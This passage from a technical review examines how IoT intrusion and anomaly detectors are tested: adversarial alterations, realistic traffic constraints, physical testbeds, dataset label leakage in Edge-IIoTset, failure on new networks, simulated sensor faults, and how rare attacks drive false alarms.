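Another approach leaves the detector as it is and adds a second check for altered inputs. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, base this check on how much each feature of an input contributed to the detector's decision. They calculate the contributions with SHAP, which takes the difference between the detector's score for that input and its average score, and divides it among the features.

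Suppose a detector's average score is 0.30 and one flow scores 0.80. SHAP might attribute the difference to the flow's packet rate (+0.45), duration (+0.10) and size (−0.05). An altered flow may have traffic statistics similar to those of unaltered flows but an unusual pattern of contributions. An autoencoder trained on the contribution patterns of unaltered traffic flags the unusual ones.

This approach needs no examples of altered attacks, so in principle it could catch a new attack method that adversarial training did not cover. In tests on CICIoT2023, Sharma and colleagues found that it detected altered attacks much better than an existing detection method.

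However, the threat model leaves out an attacker who knows about the second check. Sharma and colleagues used FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that reverses a decision. All three are designed to change the first detector's output, not to control the pattern of contributions. An attacker with full access could try to keep that pattern normal as well.

The check has drawbacks even when nobody is attacking. With the thresholds that Sharma and colleagues suggest, it would flag about 5% or 1% of unaltered cases. The gateway must run the detector and also calculate the contributions for every flow it checks. And because the autoencoder learns only from malicious traffic, it might flag harmless traffic too, since the contributions that make a flow look harmless should differ from those that make it look like an attack.

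## Do results on simulated attacks hold in real networks?

Results on simulated attacks often don't hold in real networks. Four detectors had F1 scores of about 0.97 on one IoT dataset, but when researchers tried them on two other networks, they did roughly as badly as a program that flags everything. Some simulated attacks make detectors look weaker than they are, because no device could send the altered traffic.

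### Traffic that no network could carry

Changing one traffic statistic without adjusting the others can create impossible traffic, as with the delays added to recorded data. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) sets out two requirements for an altered attack to be realistic.

An altered attack must be valid, meaning that it could exist as real traffic. If a tester raises the shortest gap between packets in a flow above the longest gap, the detector may classify the flow as harmless, but no such flow can exist. The altered attack must also be coherent, meaning that it still does its job. A flood with long gaps between its packets is possible traffic, but it no longer overloads anything, so a detector is right to classify it as harmless. Vitorino and colleagues therefore cap the shortest gap at the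 highest value recorded for that type of attack.

Attacks that met both requirements still greatly reduced recall. The simulated attacker saw only the detector's decisions and had at most 30 attempts. XGBoost's recall on IoT-23, which contains malware traffic from real devices, fell from over 99% to 68.4%. LightGBM's recall on Bot-IoT fell to 26.0%. Adding one slightly altered copy of each attack to the training data raised recall on Bot-IoT back above 97% for XGBoost, LightGBM and the random forest.

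These scores cover only attack traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would get 100%. Only 477 of the 668,522 flows in the Bot-IoT sample were harmless, which leaves about 143 for testing, too few to measure the false-positive rate reliably.

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often testers produce impossible traffic. They altered attacks with seven standard methods and discarded any impossible results, such as a connection that used two protocols at once. With the worst method, 80.3% of the altered attacks were invalid. For most methods, discarding the invalid attacks reduced the harm to the detector by 52% to almost 100%. FGSM and PGD are poorly suited to altering network traffic because they change every input.

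The data came from NSL-KDD, a 2009 collection of general network traffic, so the percentages may not apply to IoT networks. A stronger objection is that an attacker could search only among valid changes from the start, while filtering the results of an unrestricted search shows only how many of those results are usable. Vitorino and colleagues simulated such an attacker, and it did well. A test full of impossible traffic therefore doesn't show that the detector is safe, and it needs to be repeated with the right constraints.

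### A small network of real devices

A physical testbed avoids the problem because its devices can only send real traffic. *REAL-IoT* compared the two approaches on graph neural network detectors, which treat each network address as a point and each flow as a link.

The conventional tests consisted of altering the inputs with PGD, removing links or adding false points. One detector, CAGN-GAT Fusion, had an F1 score of 0.83 on unaltered data. Its score fell to 0.62 under the largest PGD changes and to 0.75 with 20% false points, but did not change when a fifth of the links were removed. Adding false points is the most realistic of these tests, since an attacker who sends from many forged addresses does much the same thing.

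The researchers used five Raspberry Pis for the physical test. One attacked, and the other four imitated smart-home devices, with traffic modelled on recordings of a smart speaker. The attacks were a flood from forged addresses, a port scan and a mixed flood. The resulting dataset has 4,161 flows from about an hour of traffic.

| Detector | F1 in original publication | F1 on testbed | Precision on testbed | Recall on testbed |
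|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-GraphSAGE | 1.00 | 0.91 | 86.9% | 96.3% |
| CAGN-GAT Fusion | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.85 | 76.1% | 96.4% |

The researchers call the drop moderate, which seems fair. Neither detector had trained on traffic from the testbed, yet both caught 96% of the attacks. Most of their mistakes were false alarms. But the baseline for E-GraphSAGE is doubtful, because one of its perfect F1 scores is reported with an accuracy of 93.6%, and the two figures can't both be right for the same test.

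Preparing the data differently lowered scores more than moving to real hardware did. CAGN-GAT Fusion had a published F1 of 0.92 on UNSW-NB15, but it scored 0.18 when the researchers trained and tested it on a version of that dataset converted to a common format. Some of the gap between a published score and a new one may therefore come from data preparation rather than the network.

The attacks on the testbed were also ordinary and were not designed to evade the detectors. The results suggest that these detectors can recognize plain floods and scans on unfamiliar devices, but don't show whether they can recognize stealth attacks.

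### A zero that gave away the answer

A detector can also score highly by using patterns in the dataset that have nothing to do with attacks. Galal (2026), in *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, found an extreme case in Edge-IIoTset, a popular dataset of industrial IoT traffic on which published results often exceed 99%.

When a packet lacks a certain field, the dataset has a zero in its place. Its creators processed the normal and attack recordings separately, and the zero is written as "0" in one set of files and "0.0" in the other. Under the dataset's instructions, researchers should treat seven columns as categories, which makes "0" and "0.0" different categories. In four of the columns, "0" occurs only in normal rows and "0.0" only in attack rows, and any one of the four is enough to classify every row correctly.

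The difference is easy to miss because common software reads both spellings as the same number when loading the file. Galal found the difference by reading the columns as text.

Galal then trained six classifiers twice, first following the instructions and then after marking all missing fields the same way and making a few smaller corrections. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless traffic.

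| Classifier | Following the instructions | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| Random forest | 1.000 | 0.934 |
| Decision tree | 1.000 | 0.927 |
| Small neural network | 1.000 | 0.786 |
| Logistic regression | 1.000 | 0.757 |
| Naive Bayes | 1.000 | 0.700 |

The test included Naive Bayes as a check for flaws in the data. The model treats every input as independent of the others, which is too crude for most real detection problems, so a perfect score suggests that the inputs reveal the label. After correction, its accuracy was 87.4%, barely above the 84.6% from labeling every row an attack.

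Published studies on Edge-IIoTset that left out the four columns, or used only numerical ones, are unaffected, and a macro-F1 of 0.95 is still respectable. Galal didn't test each correction separately. But duplicates, the other obvious explanation, made up only 0.5% of the rows, so the spelling probably accounts for most of the difference.

Galal then rebuilt the dataset from the original recordings, processing them all the same way, and tested what happens when a farm adds a device that the detector has never seen. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless traffic let through, and guessing gives 0.5. With a random split, the random forest scored 0.999. It did just as well when Galal left the soil-moisture, water-level or acidity sensor out of the training data, but its score fell to 0.508 when Galal left out the device that uses Modbus, a protocol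 for controlling industrial equipment. The small neural network did best overall and scored 0.816 on that device.

A detector may therefore work on another sensor but fail on the first pump controller added to the network. But there was only one Modbus device, so this could be a peculiarity of that recording. The data also contains little spoofing. Man-in-the-middle attacks, which include forged ARP and DNS messages, make up only 1,229 of about 1.3 million rows, and Galal warns against treating their detection as solved.

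### Moving a detector to another network

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, went further by testing detectors on data from different networks. They trained four small detectors on Edge-IIoTset and tested them, without retraining, on the Gotham dataset, which covers 104 IoT devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial control testbed. The detectors used 16 inputs that could be derived for all three datasets and included none of the four columns that revealed the label.

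The last row of the table is calculated from the share of attacks in each test set.

| Detector | F1 on Edge-IIoTset | F1 on Gotham | F1 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 0.134 |
| Small neural network | 0.972 | 0.253 | 0.104 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.102 |
| Small LSTM | 0.971 | 0.275 | 0.093 |
| A program that flags everything | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

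On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, none of the detectors beat the program that flags everything. The decision tree caught 97.6% of the attacks, but its accuracy of 7.8% implies that it also flagged about 99% of the harmless traffic. Between 5.0% and 7.2% of the detectors' alarms were correct. Flagging traffic at random would have done slightly better, since 7.3% of the traffic was attacks.

Hakim and colleagues suspected that port numbers were the cause. A port number identifies which program on a device should receive a message. If the attacks in a dataset always use the same port, a classifier can learn to recognize the port number instead of the attack. They therefore replaced exact port numbers with four groups: none, low, middle and high.

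The detectors then relied on the port groups. For the decision tree, the five most influential inputs were all port groups and accounted for 83% of the total influence. The most influential was the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021. Grouping the ports didn't remove the shortcut. It isn't clear whether it helped at all, because the study doesn't report how detectors with exact port numbers scored on the other networks.

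The 40.5% figure is odd because only 11.5% of the training traffic used ICMP, which has no ports, and almost all the rest was recorded as TCP, which always has them. Judging by the published scores, about half the training rows were attacks, so even if all the ICMP traffic was malicious, at least a sixth of the attack rows must have been recorded as TCP with no port. The processing may have mislabelled UDP floods, which Edge-IIoTset contains, as TCP and lost their ports. If so, part of this shortcut comes from another processing error.

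Two other details complicate the comparison. WUSTL-IIoT-2021 does not record TCP flags, so four of the 16 inputs were always zero. Hakim and colleagues also report that the two networks swapped places in apparent difficulty on "balanced" test sets, which are supposed to have equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases. Judging from the scores, however, these sets were about 10% attacks for Gotham and 37% for WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which may explain the reversal.

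An operator can retrain the detector on local traffic, which can help a lot. With 14,805 labelled examples from Gotham, the decision tree's F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638. The LSTM reached 0.585 with 2,961 examples but only 0.429 with 14,805, and the convolutional network never improved. Retraining also requires somebody to label thousands of local examples, including attacks, and even the best F1 is still far below 0.97.

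The much smaller drop in *REAL-IoT* shows that detectors don't always fail on a new network. The detectors in that study had more detailed inputs and faced attacks that are easy to recognize.

### Simulated faults and real ones

Injected anomalies have a similar problem, because a tidy mathematical change may look nothing like what happens to a real sensor. Attarha and Förster tested this in *Sensing the Unknowns* by training detectors on simulated faults and trying them on real faults from sensors that had aged, overheated or got dirty.

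They described a faulty reading as

reading = offset + gain × true value + noise.

A drift is an offset that grows steadily. The table shows the accuracy of an SVM trained on different simulated faults, compared with one trained on real faults.

| Faults in the training data | Humidity, degraded sensor | Humidity, dirty sensor | Carbon dioxide, degraded sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 61.3% | 44.1% | 62.8% |
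| Offset | 70.5% | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| Gain | 79.3% | 77.9% | 87.6% |
| Offset, gain and noise together | 84.4% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| Real faults | 85.3% | 84.8% | 88.9% |

Judging by its scores, the detector trained on drift gave every reading the same label in both humidity tests. Drift is also a common way to simulate a stealth attack, as in Hasan and colleagues' work on medical sensors.

Training on the combined fault worked almost as well as training on real data in all three tests, so simulation can work. However, Attarha and Förster report results for the fault sizes that worked best, and an operator without real faults wouldn't know which sizes to choose. In a fourth test, on temperature, even training on real faults gave an accuracy of only 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for always giving the same answer.

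A dirty sensor's errors depend on physical processes, but an attacker who controls the readings can make them drift in a perfectly straight line. A simulated attack can therefore be realistic without resembling any recorded fault, as long as a real attacker could make the change and would have a reason to.

By that standard, the evidence on radio attacks is poor. In *To See or Not to See*, Feng and Sehatbakhsh (2025) surveyed work on device fingerprinting, which identifies devices by their radio signals, traffic or electromagnetic emissions. They call existing attacks "largely unrealistic" because most researchers tested them only in simulation and gave the attacker a lot of access to the system. Attacks that use gradient methods such as FGSM usually alter the data after reception instead of sending a signal over the air.

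The survey found that most tests of defences used physical equipment. Mir mixed recordings of real transmitters, which also avoids part of the criticism because the signals are real, although the attacker is simulated.

### Changing radio conditions

Radio conditions may change after a detector is calibrated. Jayakumar and Dey (2026), in *Graph-Spectral Fusion of Wavelet Packets and Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Detection*, simulated this for 24 industrial sensors. They calibrated their detector on normal data with a strong signal, then tested it at four levels of degradation.

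| Level | Fall in signal-to-noise ratio | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | None | None |
| Mild | 5 dB | None |
| Moderate | 10 dB | Stronger fading, 10% of links rearranged |
| Severe | 15 dB | Still stronger fading, 25% of links rearranged, anomaly altered by up to 25% |

The detector had an AUC of 0.922 under matched conditions, and it continued to outperform the competing methods as conditions got worse. Jayakumar and Dey attribute this to its reliance on disagreement between neighbouring sensors. Noise that affects every sensor equally mostly cancels out when neighbours are compared. The moderate and severe levels change several conditions at once, so the test doesn't show which change does the most harm.

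Testing with random noise also doesn't show that the detector could withstand an attacker. Noise changes the inputs in random directions, while an attacker can change each one in the direction that lowers the score. Suppose a score depends equally on 100 inputs, and a small change to any one input moves the score up or down by 0.01. If noise changes all 100, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.1. An attacker making changes of the same size can lower it by 1.0. If attacks normally score 0.5 above the detector's threshold, the detector would almost never miss one because of noise, but it would miss every attack altered in this way.

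The simulated anomaly also suited the detector, because it always affected the part of the signal that the detector is designed to examine, where neighbouring sensors disagree most. An attacker who controlled several neighbouring sensors could change their readings together and cause much less disagreement. Jayakumar and Dey leave such attackers to future work.

Hakim and colleagues also found that the detectors that coped best with a new network were worse at resisting an attacker. The small neural network and the LSTM did best on Gotham, but their accuracy fell by 88 percentage points in a query test, twice the drop of the other two detectors. The test used only 100 examples per detector, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

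Some evidence from real radios is encouraging. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) tested a system that recognizes ships by small peculiarities in their transmissions. The test used 33 ships that each claimed another's identity, and it took place at least ten days after the system had learned each ship's signal. The AUC was 0.991. The false-positive rate was 4.9%, but only after the researchers reset the threshold with newer recordings, so the system needs some maintenance. The impostors were ordinary ships with their own radios, and a transmitter built to imitate another ship's signal would be a harder test.

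### When attacks are rare

As Goldschmidt and Chudá's example showed, about half of even a very good detector's alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Mir's best classifier, with a recall of 92.7% and a false-positive rate of 3.5%, would do worse. If one sequence in 1,000 is an attack, a million sequences include 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless ones. The classifier would catch 927 of the attacks and wrongly flag 34,965 harmless sequences, so only 2.6% of its 35,892 alarms would be correct.

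In general, if p is the share of attacks,

precision = recall × p / (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)).

| Share of attacks | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 43% (the test set) | 95% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 2.6% |

A network that checked one sequence a minute would have one or two attacks a day and about 50 false alarms.

Test sets rarely have such a small share of attacks. Attacks made up 43% of Mir's test set, 41% of Galal's rebuilt dataset and 85% of the version of Edge-IIoTset in which Galal first found the two spellings. Including many attacks is useful because a realistic test set of 1,679 sequences would contain only one or two, too few to give a useful estimate of recall. Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the mix of attacks and harmless traffic, as long as the kinds of each stay the same, so a reader can put both into the formula with a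 more realistic share of attacks. Precision, F1 and accuracy do depend on the mix and can't be carried over to real networks.

A test set with a large share of attacks can have too few harmless sequences to measure a very low false-positive rate, and the formula can't fix that. If one sequence in 1,000 is an attack, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1% for half the alarms to be right. Mir's test set had 954 harmless sequences, so even a detector that raised no false alarms on them might have a true false-positive rate of 0.3%. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes more than 3,000 harmless sequences with no false alarms.

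Operators can reduce false alarms by waiting for a second alarm. If the mistakes were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would raise the share of correct alarms from 2.6% to about 41% and lower recall to 86%. But Mir's false alarms all came from moving users, and a user who has just triggered one is probably still moving, so the mistakes are probably not independent.

### What a test report should state

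Readers can judge how far a result applies to their own network only if the report gives enough detail. At a minimum, it should state:

- Where the tester made the changes: in the detector's input table, in recorded packets or over the air. If it was in the table, the report should list the rules that kept the traffic possible and explain how the tester checked that the attack would still work.
- The threat model, including how many attempts the attacker gets. For radio attacks, Feng and Sehatbakhsh would add whether the radio channel is real or simulated and whether the genuine device is transmitting at the same time.
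- How the tester prepared the data, including the treatment of missing values and duplicates, and whether attack and harmless recordings went through the same software. Galal recommends including a deliberately weak classifier, whose score would reveal an answer hidden in the data.
- How the tester separated training data from test data. A random split of rows is the easiest test. A score for a device, building or network that the detector has never seen is worth much more.
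- Who set the threshold, with what data, and whether that data included attacks or came from the test set.
- The number of attacks caught and missed and of harmless cases flagged and passed, for each type of attack. The report should also state how long one case lasts, so that an operator can convert the false-positive rate into alarms per day.
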